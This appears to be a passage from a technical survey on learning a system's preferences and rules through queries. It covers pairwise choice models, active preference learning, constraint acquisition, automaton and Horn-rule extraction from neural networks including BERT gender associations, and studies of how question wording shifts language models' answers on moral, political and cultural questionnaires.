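The Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose a system picks A over B 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and B over C two-thirds of the time (odds of 2 to 1). In the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so the system should pick A over C with odds of 6 to 1, or 85.7% of the time. The Thurstonian model with equal noise on every option predicts 86.5%. Detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of answers.

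In either model, choices depend only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The amount of noise sets the unit of measurement, so a gap of 1 describes how reliably the system picks one option over the other, not how much it cares about the outcome. The same is true of the utilities that researchers have fitted to language models since 2025. If a system picks A over B every time, those answers put no upper limit on the gap between A and B, and that limit has to come from other comparisons.

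### Transitivity when choices are uncertain

A system with perfectly ordered utilities will still sometimes contradict itself if its answers are noisy. Suppose a Bradley–Terry system picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, which means it picks A over C 84% of the time. Asking about each pair once will still produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in about 15% of attempts. Transitivity therefore has to be defined as a condition on the choice probabilities.

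*Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if the system picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. This is enough for a ranking by majority choice to exist. A system that picks A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each violates it, and no set of scores in either model can reproduce those choices. (A system that switches at random between several consistent rankings can behave this way.)

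*Strong stochastic transitivity* requires that if a system picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this requirement, because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. The Thurstonian model also satisfies it if every option has the same noise.

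With unequal noise, the Thurstonian model can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose option A has utility 1.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 2, while options B and C have utilities 1 and 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 each. The system picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 92% of the time, but A over C only 77% of the time. A questioner who fitted a model with equal noise would mistake A's greater noise for lower utility.

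Even strong stochastic transitivity is a looser condition than the Bradley–Terry model. If a system chooses A over B 75% of the time, B over C 67% of the time and A over C 76% of the time, it satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but the Bradley–Terry model implies that it should choose A over C 86% of the time. A questioner can test that prediction only by asking about A and C directly.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

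A list of 500 outcomes contains 500 × 499/2 = 124,750 pairs, but if the oracle never errs and its preferences are transitive, the questioner needs to ask about very few of them. There are 500! possible rankings, so by the log₂ bound any method needs at least log₂(500!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 3,770. The questioner can come close to this minimum by inserting the outcomes into a ranking one at a time. Each new outcome is compared with the middle one in the ranking, then with the middle one in the half where it belongs, and so on. This takes at most 3,989 comparisons, about 3% of the pairs, and the remaining preferences follow from transitivity.

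Noisy answers can cancel out the saving in questions. If every answer were right 70% of the time, getting all 3,989 comparisons right with 99% confidence would take 162 repetitions of each, by Hoeffding's bound. That is about 646,000 questions, more than five times the number needed to ask about every pair once. In a random utility model, though, the error rate varies from pair to pair. The system nearly always gives the same answer for outcomes with very different utilities, so most of the repetitions are needed for pairs that are almost tied.

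Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, work out how to divide questions among pairs of options to learn which option the respondent prefers in every pair. The respondents compare two responses from a language model, and their choices train a reward model, which scores responses during training. Each pair has a list of numerical features, and the gap between the two responses' scores is a weighted sum of those features, so an answer about one pair also provides evidence about others.

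Many earlier methods chose questions to reduce the overall uncertainty in the estimated weights or predicted gaps. Zhao and Jun object that this can waste questions on pairs whose order is already clear. Suppose the estimated gap is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.3 for another. A method that targets the widest interval would choose the first pair, even though that whole interval lies above zero and the questioner already knows which response is better. The next question should be about the second pair because its interval, though narrower, includes zero.

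Their design divides the uncertainty about each pair's gap by the size of the gap, then allocates questions to make the largest ratio as small as possible. Since the true gaps are unknown, the algorithm estimates them as the answers come in. Zhao and Jun prove a bound on the number of questions that depends on how difficult the particular set of pairs is, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. They also offer a simpler method that picks one question at a time, and report that their methods need fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic data. The theory assumes that no pair is exactly tied.

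Under the Bradley–Terry model, answers about near-ties also give more information about the score gap. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the first option. This product is 0.25 for an exact tie and 0.045 for a gap of 3, so an answer about a near-tie gives about five times as much information as one about a gap of 3.

But all of this assumes that the noise is independent between answers. Suppose a chatbot's true score for A is 0.1 higher than for B, but whichever option is listed first gets a bonus of 0.5. If the questioner always lists A second, the chatbot picks it only 40% of the time, and repeating the question makes the questioner more confident of the wrong order. The same bonus would not reverse the order of a pair with a gap of 3. Like Lang and Baum's algorithm, a method that seeks out near-ties asks most of its questions where a small persistent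 error is most likely to lead to a wrong conclusion.

### Asking only what a decision requires

Often the questioner doesn't need the whole ranking. Finding which of 500 outcomes a system most prefers takes 499 error-free comparisons, about an eighth as many as a full sort. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) develops this idea for auctions in which people bid on bundles of items. The auctioneer wants to divide the items to maximize the bidders' total valuation.

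Learning bidders' preferences in an auction can be framed as query learning. Each item is a yes/no feature, each bundle is a case, and each bidder's valuation is a target function. Asking "how much would you pay for this bundle?" is a membership query answered with a number. The questions need to cover bundles because the values of individual items don't always add up. A left shoe is worth little without the right one, and a second pair may add little to the first.

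An auctioneer can need far fewer questions to find the best division of items than to learn each bidder's full valuation. Suppose bidder A is a collector who will pay $100 for a complete set of 20 items, but at most $50 if any item is missing. Bidder B will pay at most $50 even for the full set. No division of the items can be worth more than $100, so the auctioneer can give everything to A. Establishing this takes 22 questions: one to A about the full set, 20 to A about the sets with one item missing, and one to B about the full set. These answers limit the value of every other bundle because bidders can throw unwanted items away, so a smaller bundle is never worth more than a larger one that contains it. To learn both valuations completely, the auctioneer might have to ask each bidder about more than a million bundles.

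Blum and colleagues also consider a more powerful question, the *demand query*, which sets a price for each item and asks which bundle the bidder would buy. If A values each item separately, the auctioneer can ask A for those values and then offer B the items at those prices. B will buy the items worth more to B than to A, which gives the best division. With n items, this takes n + 1 questions, however complicated B's preferences are.

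Some preferences remain hard to learn. Blum and colleagues adapt a construction of Angluin's in which a buyer is satisfied by any matching pair of shoes, or by one secret bundle that contains a single shoe from each pair. Learning this preference exactly takes an exponential number of questions, because the learner has to guess the secret bundle. Dividing the items between two such buyers takes only a polynomial number. But they also construct either-or preferences for which even finding the best division takes a number of questions that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of items, and demand queries don't help.

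The analysis assumes honest bidders. Auctions can encourage honesty by charging each winner based on how their presence affects everyone else, which makes telling the truth the best strategy.

### Learning constraints from partial cases

Someone who can recognise a bad timetable may not be able to write down what makes one good. Constraint acquisition recovers those requirements from yes/no answers. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) describes the active form of this method as a special case of exact learning. If the questioner can show only complete timetables, it may need exponentially many questions. Bessiere, Coletta and colleagues avoid this in *Constraint Acquisition via Partial Queries* (2013) by also asking about partial timetables.

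Their worked example has five variables and can be read as a timetable of five lessons, each in one of five rooms. Lessons 1 and 5 must share a room, and lessons 3 and 4 must not. The questioner knows only that each requirement says "same room" or "different rooms" about some pair of lessons. Their algorithm, QuAcq, begins by proposing room 1 for every lesson, and the user says no. It then shows parts of the same timetable:

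| Lessons shown, all in room 1 | Acceptable? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | None of these three need different rooms |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | no | Lesson 4 is part of the problem |
| 4 | yes | Nothing, since each requirement concerns two lessons |
| 4, 1, 2 | yes | Lesson 4 can share with 1 and 2, so the problem involves lesson 3 |
| 4, 3 | no | Lessons 3 and 4 are enough to cause the problem |

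This timetable breaks only one possible requirement on lessons 3 and 4, "different rooms", so QuAcq has found its first constraint. QuAcq repeatedly splits the variables in half, so the number of questions it needs to locate a broken constraint grows only logarithmically with the number of variables.

A "yes" means only that the fragment breaks no requirement. It doesn't guarantee that the rest of the timetable can be completed, and working out whether it can could be extremely hard. The user must also be able to judge a fragment while leaving everything else open. That is difficult to arrange with a chatbot, because a real request always has some language, length and tone.

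*Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the work, corrects the original QuAcq algorithm. It reports that if the true requirements were not on the list of candidates, the original either learned the wrong ones or stopped because nothing on the list fitted the answers. The new version assumes that the list contains the true requirements and always returns a result. As with the ten-question refusal method, the questioner has to justify that assumption separately.

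Even when the number of questions grows logarithmically, the total can be large. Lazaar, one of QuAcq's authors, reported in a 2017 talk, *Constraint Acquisition*, that QuAcq needs more than 8,000 questions to learn the rules of Sudoku. A Sudoku grid has 810 pairs of cells that must differ, so this is about ten questions per constraint. Few people would answer that many questions, but the oracle can also be a program. Bessiere and colleagues mention a case in which the questions went to a robot's simulator.

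The method is also fragile, because each time the user says yes, QuAcq permanently deletes every candidate constraint that the example breaks. If the user had mistakenly accepted lessons 3 and 4 in the same room, QuAcq would have deleted the true requirement, and no later answer could have restored it. Methods that learn constraints from a given set of examples can handle noisy answers, but *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) reports that no method that chooses its own questions can.

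## Querying trained networks and agents for their rules, from 1994

Since the 1990s, researchers have also queried machines whose rules nobody knows. A trained neural network can classify thousands of cases in the time a person needs for a few, and many networks always give the same answer to the same input. Researchers can answer a membership query by running the network on the case. They cannot answer equivalence queries this way, and the methods below differ mainly in what they use instead.

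### Decision trees from a network's answers

Early methods of extracting rules from a network searched through the possible rules. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) treated the task as learning with queries, and reported that this was more efficient than searching. Their 1996 paper, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that describes a network's behaviour with a decision tree, a flowchart of tests that ends in a classification.

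An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer examples for each new test as the tree grows, because every test divides them among more branches. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating more examples and having the network classify them. To choose the next test for requests that name a drug and ask for a dose, for example, it generates random requests with those two features until it has at least 1,000 examples. It first extends the branch where the tree's disagreements with the network affect the most cases.

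TREPAN samples each branch separately, without using equivalence queries, and stops dividing a branch when the sample gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases there belong to a single class. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik also capped each tree at 15 tests.

They scored the trees on *fidelity*, the share of test cases on which tree and network agree. It ranged from 85.7% for a task on DNA sequences to 95.9% for predicting a politician's party from voting records. Fidelity is different from accuracy, because a tree and a network can be similarly accurate but err on different cases. On the DNA task, the network was right 90.6% of the time and the tree 87.6%. Since the task has two classes, these figures and the 85.7% fidelity together imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of cases, which raises the tree's accuracy but lowers its fidelity.

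Another weakness is that TREPAN can query the network with combinations of feature values that never occur in practice, because it draws each feature's value separately, according to how often it occurs in the training data. Some of the tree's 15 tests then describe the network's behaviour on inputs it will never receive.

### L* on recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state vector, after each symbol. It therefore resembles the finite-state machines that L* recovers, except that it can have infinitely many states. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav ran L* with such a network as the oracle.

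To replace the equivalence query, they build a second hypothesis about the network's rule from its state vectors. They divide the space of possible vectors into regions and treat each region as one state of a finite machine. If this machine and L*'s hypothesis classify a string differently, at least one of them is wrong, and running the network on that string shows which. If L*'s hypothesis is wrong, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise, a region contains vectors that lead to different behaviour, and the method splits it.

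Suppose a network has learned to end a conversation at the second rude message, and one region contains both its starting vector and its vector after one rude message. The region machine treats them as one state, but L*'s hypothesis separates them because one more rude message ends the conversation only in the second case. Querying the network confirms that the results differ, so the region has to be split and L*'s hypothesis doesn't change.

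Every counterexample found this way is real, so every state in the final machine reflects something the network does. The method can still stop too early, because the two guesses can match and both be wrong about the network.

Weiss and colleagues compared this with random sampling on two networks they had trained to recognise balanced brackets in strings that also contained letters. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Within 400 seconds, L* with the region machine recovered the bracket rule to a nesting depth of eight for both networks. Random sampling reached depth two for one and three for the other, because random strings rarely contain deeply nested balanced brackets. The region method also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks wrongly accepted.

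They found worse errors in a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network had made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that it accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which contain no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The test set had not revealed the problem because it came from the same source as the training data. PAC guarantees share this limitation.

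But the method did not recover the email network's rule. L* produced a 134-state machine whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, then ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could represent what the network had learned. A questioner can therefore prove that a network breaks its intended rule long before they can say what rule it follows. The method also needs the network's state vectors, which outsiders can rarely see in a commercial model.

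### Certifying preferences with a short test

Sometimes the questioner wants to know only whether an agent's preferences are acceptable. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown, Schneider, Dragan and Niekum looked for the smallest set of questions that, like a driving test, would certify that an agent's choices will be good by the tester's standards.

In the simplest version, the agent scores outcomes by a weighted sum of known features and always picks the highest score. Each forced choice then establishes an inequality between the weights. Suppose a delivery robot scores a route as *a* times its clearance from pedestrians in metres, plus *b* times the minutes it saves. Suppose also that on a particular map, any robot with *b* > 0 and *a* > 2*b* will take the route the tester considers best. Two questions are enough:

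1. Would it rather save a minute or save nothing? Choosing the minute shows that *b* > 0.
2. Would it rather have one more metre of clearance or save two more minutes? Choosing the clearance shows that *a* > 2*b*.

The tester still doesn't know whether *a* is three times *b* or three hundred times *b*, but the decision doesn't depend on the ratio, just as it didn't in the auction example.

The certificate is valid only if the test's assumptions hold. On another map, the best route may depend on a different inequality. A robot could also pass the test and then behave badly if its preferences also depended on a feature missing from the tester's list, or if its answers on the test did not match its choices on the road.

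### Horn rules and how to learn them

A Horn rule is an if–then rule whose first part lists features that are all present, and whose second part names one further feature or declares the case impossible. The refusal rule from the ten-feature example has this form if we count the cases the chatbot answers as accepted. The chatbot answers a request that names a drug and asks for a dose only if the user claims to be a clinician, so the rule is "drug, dose → clinician". If it also refuses every request for a diagnosis, a second rule is "diagnosis → impossible".

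The algorithm that Angluin, Frazier and Pitt published in 1992 learns a whole set of such rules. It starts with no rules, so its first hypothesis is that the chatbot answers everything. After each equivalence query, it handles the counterexample as follows:

1. If the chatbot *refuses* the counterexample, the algorithm compares it with each refused request it has stored. It forms a request from only the features the two share and asks a membership query about it. If the chatbot refuses this smaller request too, it replaces the stored one. If no comparison produces a smaller refused request, the algorithm stores the counterexample itself.
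2. It then rebuilds the hypothesis. For each stored request, it adds every Horn rule that could explain the refusal: one rule for each absent feature, and one that declares the combination impossible.
3. If the chatbot *answers* the counterexample, the algorithm deletes every rule that this request breaks.

Here is a run with five features, where the chatbot's only rule is "drug, dose → clinician":

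| Counterexample | Reply | Rules in the next hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| drug, dose, English | refused | drug, dose, English → clinician; → bullet points; → impossible |
| drug, dose, English, clinician | answered | drug, dose, English → clinician |
| drug, dose, bullet points | refused | drug, dose → clinician; → English; → bullet points; → impossible |
| drug, dose, clinician | answered | drug, dose → clinician |

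In the third row, the new request and the stored one share only "drug" and "dose". A membership query shows that the chatbot also refuses this smaller request, so the rule no longer includes "English". The run takes five equivalence queries and one membership query.

The algorithm relies on the fact that, under Horn rules, if the chatbot answers two requests, it must also answer the request with exactly the features they share.

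### Adapting the algorithm to a language model

Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) adapted this algorithm to language models in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*. (The lead author, Sophie Blum, is not the Blum of the auction study.) They had to deal with three obstacles.

The model can't answer equivalence queries, so Blum and colleagues replaced each one with a random sample of cases, the substitute that Angluin had described.

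The model also takes sentences as input, while the algorithm works with lists of features. So they wrote a template with a blank for the first word, followed by "was born [year] in [continent] and is a [occupation]", and a lookup table that turns features into words.

The third obstacle is that a network's behaviour need not fit any set of Horn rules. Suppose the chatbot answers dose requests from either clinicians or carers, so it answers "drug, dose, clinician" and "drug, dose, carer" but refuses "drug, dose". No set of Horn rules can reproduce this, because the refused request contains exactly what the two answered requests share. If the oracle returns "drug, dose" as a counterexample, the 1992 algorithm proposes three rules: the request needs a clinician, it needs a carer, and it is impossible. The answered clinician request eliminates the last two rules, and the answered carer request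 eliminates the first. The hypothesis is then empty again, so the oracle can keep returning "drug, dose" and the algorithm never stops. Blum and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

They solve this by aiming for the *Horn envelope*, the strongest set of Horn rules that the target never breaks. The new algorithm stores every accepted case. If a refused case is exactly what several accepted cases have in common, no Horn rule can exclude it without also excluding one of them. The algorithm records the refused case as an exception, so it can't come back as a counterexample.

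Every rule in a correctly learned envelope holds without exception, but the envelope can omit most of what the system does. If the clinician-or-carer rule is the chatbot's only rule, the envelope is empty, because every refused request is the overlap of two answered ones. A questioner who saw only the envelope would conclude that the chatbot never refuses. If the chatbot also refused all requests for a diagnosis, the envelope would contain that rule but still omit the one about doses.

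Exceptions also increase the number of queries the method may need. With n features, h rules in the envelope and k exceptions, the proven limit is (2n + 1)(h + k) equivalence queries. For the clinician-or-carer rule with ten features, k is 64 and the limit is 1,344, more than the 1,024 possible requests. The method is guaranteed to be efficient only when the target is nearly Horn.

Blum and colleagues prove that this difficulty extends beyond their algorithm. Suppose every feature gets a twin that is present exactly when the feature is absent. "Drug, dose → clinician or carer" then becomes "drug, dose, no clinician, no carer → impossible", which is a Horn rule. Any rule with alternatives in its conclusion translates in the same way. A polynomial-time method for learning envelopes would therefore learn arbitrary sets of such rules in polynomial time, a problem that learning theorists already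 knew to be hard. The twins don't help in practice, because the requirement that one of each pair be present is not a Horn rule either, and it creates a huge number of exceptions of its own.

### Occupation and gender in BERT

Blum and colleagues tested four models from the BERT family, older language models that fill in missing words and do not hold conversations. Each case combined a period of birth, a continent, one of ten occupations and a gender. The researchers gave the model a sentence that included everything except the gender and had its first word missing, and the model assigned probabilities to that word. They counted the case as accepted if the more probable of "He" and "She" matched its gender. The rule "nurse, male → impossible" means the model never ranks "He" above "She" for a nurse.

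They ran the algorithm ten times on each model, with a limit of 50, 100 or 200 simulated equivalence queries. This table shows how many of the ten runs with a limit of 100 produced each rule. A dash means fewer than seven.

| Rule | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse: never "He" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematician: never "She" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
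| Banker: never "She" | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Priest: never "She" | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Footballer: never "She" | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Diplomat: never "She" | 10 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Lawyer: never "She" | 9 | – | 8 | 10 |
| Dancer: never "He" | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| Singer: never "He" | – | 10 | – | – |
| Fashion designer: never "He" | – | – | – | 10 |

With 200 queries, the first five rules appeared in all ten runs for every model. Longer runs also produced rules with more conditions. In all ten runs, BERT-large ranked "She" first for a lawyer only if the sentence placed the birth in Australia. The average run on BERT-base took about three hours with 100 queries and twelve with 200.

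Blum and colleagues also ran a simpler test on the same models, averaging the gap between the two pronouns' probabilities for each occupation, and its results agree with the rules. That is reassuring, but it also means the main findings could have been reached without the algorithm. The algorithm can also find combinations, such as the one with lawyers and Australia, that an average over each occupation would hide.

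The rules also don't record how much more probable one pronoun was than the other. For one sentence about a nurse, based on the record of a real man, a model gave "She" a probability of 79% and "He" 7%. A split of 41% to 40% would have supported the same rule. Every question also used the same template. Blum and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a template's tense changed the associations between gender and occupation, so "never" in these rules means never in sentences of this form.

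The experiment was also small enough to check by brute force. Counting "unknown" as a possible value, the template has 6 periods, 10 places and 11 occupations, so it produces 660 sentences. Running each model on all of them would have shown its complete behaviour on the template. Querying is useful only when there are far too many cases to list.

### Decision trees with a guarantee

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) returned to the same four models in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, using TREPAC, a descendant of TREPAN. They point out that the earlier study gave no PAC guarantee because it limited the number of simulated equivalence queries. TREPAC draws all its sentences at random in advance and fits a tree to the model's answers.

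The usual PAC bound assumes that the recovered rule fits every example in the sample. Ozaki and colleagues extend it to trees that get up to k examples wrong, which requires a larger sample. They required a 90% probability that the tree would disagree with the model on at most 20% of sentences. Learning a tree with three tests then takes 124 sentences if the tree must fit them all, and 277 if it may get ten wrong. The theorem still assumes that some tree in the class would match the model perfectly.

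Ozaki and colleagues' version of the template allows only 360 sentences, while the required samples ranged from 124 to 546. Asking about every sentence would have taken fewer queries than the largest sample. Because the set was small, they could compute the true error. With ten tests and 409 draws, the trees disagreed with the models on between 0.9% and 5.6% of sentences on average, far below the guaranteed 20%.

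They used a partly different list of occupations, but the results from the trees were similar to those from the Horn rules. Occupation mattered most, and "nurse → female" made up half of the common rules they read off the trees. A tree predicts a pronoun for every sentence, even when it is wrong, whereas a Horn envelope makes no prediction where it has no rule. If the questioner has learned the envelope correctly, each rule in it can be relied on alone. One exact rule may be more useful than a tree with 95% fidelity to someone who wants to know whether a system *ever* does a certain thing.

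### Letting the oracle say "unsure"

BERT had to rank one pronoun above the other even when it had almost no basis for a choice. In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a language model can decline to answer. They described a robot's task to Mixtral, an open-weight language model, and asked it whether particular sequences of coloured tiles satisfied the description. The robot had to reach a recharging tile, avoid lava and, if it entered water, dry off before recharging. The experiment therefore measures how well a language model serves as an oracle for somebody else's rule, rather than recovering the model's own.

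When they allowed only "yes" or "no", Mixtral often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then gave a definite answer. They added "unsure" as a third option and compared two learners. One was L*, which cannot represent a missing answer, so they recorded "unsure" as "no". The other finds two of the smallest machines that fit the answers so far and asks about a sequence on which the two machines differ. If the reply is "unsure", it asks another question.

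The polite-and-rude system shows how recording "unsure" as "no" can distort the result. One question L* asks to fill in its table is whether the conversation has ended after the messages "rude, polite, rude". The true answer is yes, but if the oracle is unsure and L* records "no", the row for "rude, polite" becomes identical to the row for the empty conversation. The learned model then treats a polite message as cancelling a rude one. The table still passes both of its checks, so only an equivalence query would expose the false rule.

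In the experiments, allowing "unsure" improved the results for both learners. The improvement was larger for L*, even though it treats "unsure" as "no". One likely reason is that most tile sequences break at least one of the robot's rules, so "no" is usually a good guess. Treating "unsure" as "no" would probably do much more harm for a target that accepts most cases.

The learner that skipped unsure replies did as well as L* or better throughout, and its advantage was clearest when the description omitted the drying rule or the model had to answer yes or no. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' explanation is that L* has to fill in every entry in its table, including many that hardly affect the final machine, and each entry is another chance for a made-up answer. The other learner asks only questions that separate two plausible hypotheses.

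Even with all three rules in Mixtral's prompt, the learner could not recover the task from Mixtral's answers alone. It also needed 5 to 15 rounds of evidence from recorded demonstrations of the robot at work. In a sample transcript, Mixtral tended to check one rule and answer immediately. For example, it accepted "yellow, blue" because the sequence contained a recharging tile, without considering the water. It did even worse when asked to write out the whole machine, producing what looked like random structure. A language model can thus give usable answers about individual cases but still do poorly at writing out the rule, even when the rule is in its prompt.

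In more recent work, the language model is the one inferring the rules. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) had models guess a hidden regular expression, a compact notation for the same kind of rule that a finite-state machine follows. After each wrong guess, a program that had the target expression computed exact counterexamples, and the model reflected on them and repaired its guess. On the hardest problems, this raised the success rate from 3.2% with ordinary prompting to 38.1% in one collection, and from 38.9% to 74.1% in another. Someone questioning a chatbot could also use a language model to propose hypotheses about the chatbot's rules, but would have to find the counterexamples by testing cases.

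## Questionnaires for language models and the effect of their wording, from 2023

The BERT experiments used the same template for every question, so they could not show how much the answers depended on the template. From 2023, researchers gave chatbots moral, political and cultural questionnaires, many of them written for people. They soon found that changing the form of a question could change the answer even when the meaning stayed the same.

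### One probability from six wordings

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 models on 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 of them, one action is clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian rather than speeding up. The other 680 are dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die.

Each dilemma had six forms, made from three templates that differ in how the model has to state its choice, each with the two actions in both orders. Each model answered every form ten times, at a setting that lets its answers vary. An action's *action likelihood* under a form is the share of answers that pick it, and its *marginal action likelihood* is the average over the six forms.

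An average near 50% has two possible explanations. The model may be undecided whatever the wording, or it may answer firmly but differently under different wordings. Scherrer and colleagues separate the two using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If p is the share of answers for one of two options, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when the model always gives the same answer, 0.72 for an 80–20 split and 1 for an even split. It follows from their definitions that the entropy of the averaged answers is the sum of two parts: the average entropy within each form and the disagreement between forms. Here are three imaginary models that all average 50%, in a test that changes only the order of the options:

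| Model | Picks A when A is first | Picks A when A is second | Entropy within forms | Disagreement between forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Usually picks the first option | 80% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases, but several of the smallest did not do so reliably. Three small OpenAI models answered confidently under each question form, but their answers depended on the order of the options and the question template. Small models from Google and BigScience were unsure under every form. In the dilemmas, most models were uncertain, but GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 had clear preferences and largely agreed with one another. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced this agreement.

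Their treatment of refusals makes the results slightly harder to interpret. They told models not to decline and discarded invalid answers. If a model gave no valid answer to some form of a question, they recorded a likelihood of 50%, the same as for a model with no preference.

### Forced and open answers to a political test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option. The test places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found twelve earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of these had instructed the model to pick one of the four answers.

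Röttger and colleagues first tested ten models without instructing them to choose an answer. The most compliant model picked an answer for 76% of the propositions, and four models never picked one. In 95 of 100 sampled replies without a valid choice, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Firmer instructions had mixed effects. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain order to choose but stopped complying when the prompt added "or I will lose my job", while two versions of GPT-4 hardly ever complied. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only under pressure, researchers have little basis for saying it holds that view.

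The researchers then tried ten almost identical wordings on the two most compliant models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Mistral's answers reversed in this way on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5's on 23. The researchers had set the models to answer deterministically, so these reversals weren't due to chance. Each model's overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test, although both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart.

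The last experiment asked for open-ended text that took a clear stance, such as a blog post. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in the open-ended one, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition. This suggests that at least one format encourages a particular answer regardless of content. Negating the propositions helps to test this, because a model answering from opinion should reverse its answer, while one that agrees out of habit should not. Röttger and colleagues cite an earlier study that tried this on GPT-3.5. The model stayed in the same quarter but came out much closer to the centre, as it would if it had both a leaning and a habit of agreeing.

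*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the fixed-choice test as a consistent basis for comparing many models, and cites evidence that models lean the same way politically on different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results are compatible with that, since rewording the multiple-choice questions changed the size of each model's leaning and many individual opinions, but not the leaning's direction. When the questions were open-ended, however, most of the economic answers that changed moved to the right.

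### More consistency in larger models

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found language models more consistent than they had expected. They asked more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics and compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions, multiple-choice and open formats, and four languages. Their inconsistency score is 0 if a model's answers never change and about 0.46 if it switches completely between two answers.

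Across related questions about the same topic, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 averaged 0.19, while the 84 people who took the same test averaged 0.29. The model's scores varied widely by topic, from about 0 on women's rights to about 0.4 on euthanasia, and the human participants' scores also varied. Before the training that turned it into a chatbot, the model averaged 0.12, and its scores varied much less between topics. Most models were somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones.

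Moore and colleagues probably disagree with Röttger and colleagues partly because of the choice of models. Moore and colleagues base their favourable conclusion on models with at least 34 billion parameters, and most of the smaller ones they tried tended to pick options in certain positions. The two studies also count inconsistency differently. Röttger and colleagues recorded a contradiction even if only one wording in ten produced the opposite answer, whereas Moore and colleagues used an average, which one odd answer in ten barely changes.

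### Three assumptions about cultural values

Other researchers use questionnaires to find out which culture's values a model's answers resemble. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind this work:

- *Stability*: a model's cultural leanings do not depend on how the questioner lays out the questions.
- *Extrapolability*: if a model agrees with a culture on a few issues, it will tend to agree with it on others.
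- *Steerability*: a prompt can make the model answer as people from a particular culture would.

They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. In most experiments they turned off random sampling and averaged three runs.

The first stability experiment used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four ordered answers. Khan and colleagues reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important". Separately, they changed whether the model had to reply with a number or the text of the answer. They converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the effects with the standard deviation between 15 countries' answers, which was 0.114. The effects of format were often larger than this standard deviation. By their formula, an effect of 0.114 means the average answer moved by 0.228, which is equivalent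 to about two in three answers moving one step in the same direction.

The second experiment looked for preferences in decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. There were 100 pairs for each of six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to describe national cultures. The models rated the letters, and Khan and colleagues varied four features of the task:

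| What changed | Range of effects across the six dimensions | Dimensions with p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.025–0.168 | 3 |
| A scale of four, five or six points | 0.031–0.088 | 4 |
| Role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 0.064–0.367 | 3 |
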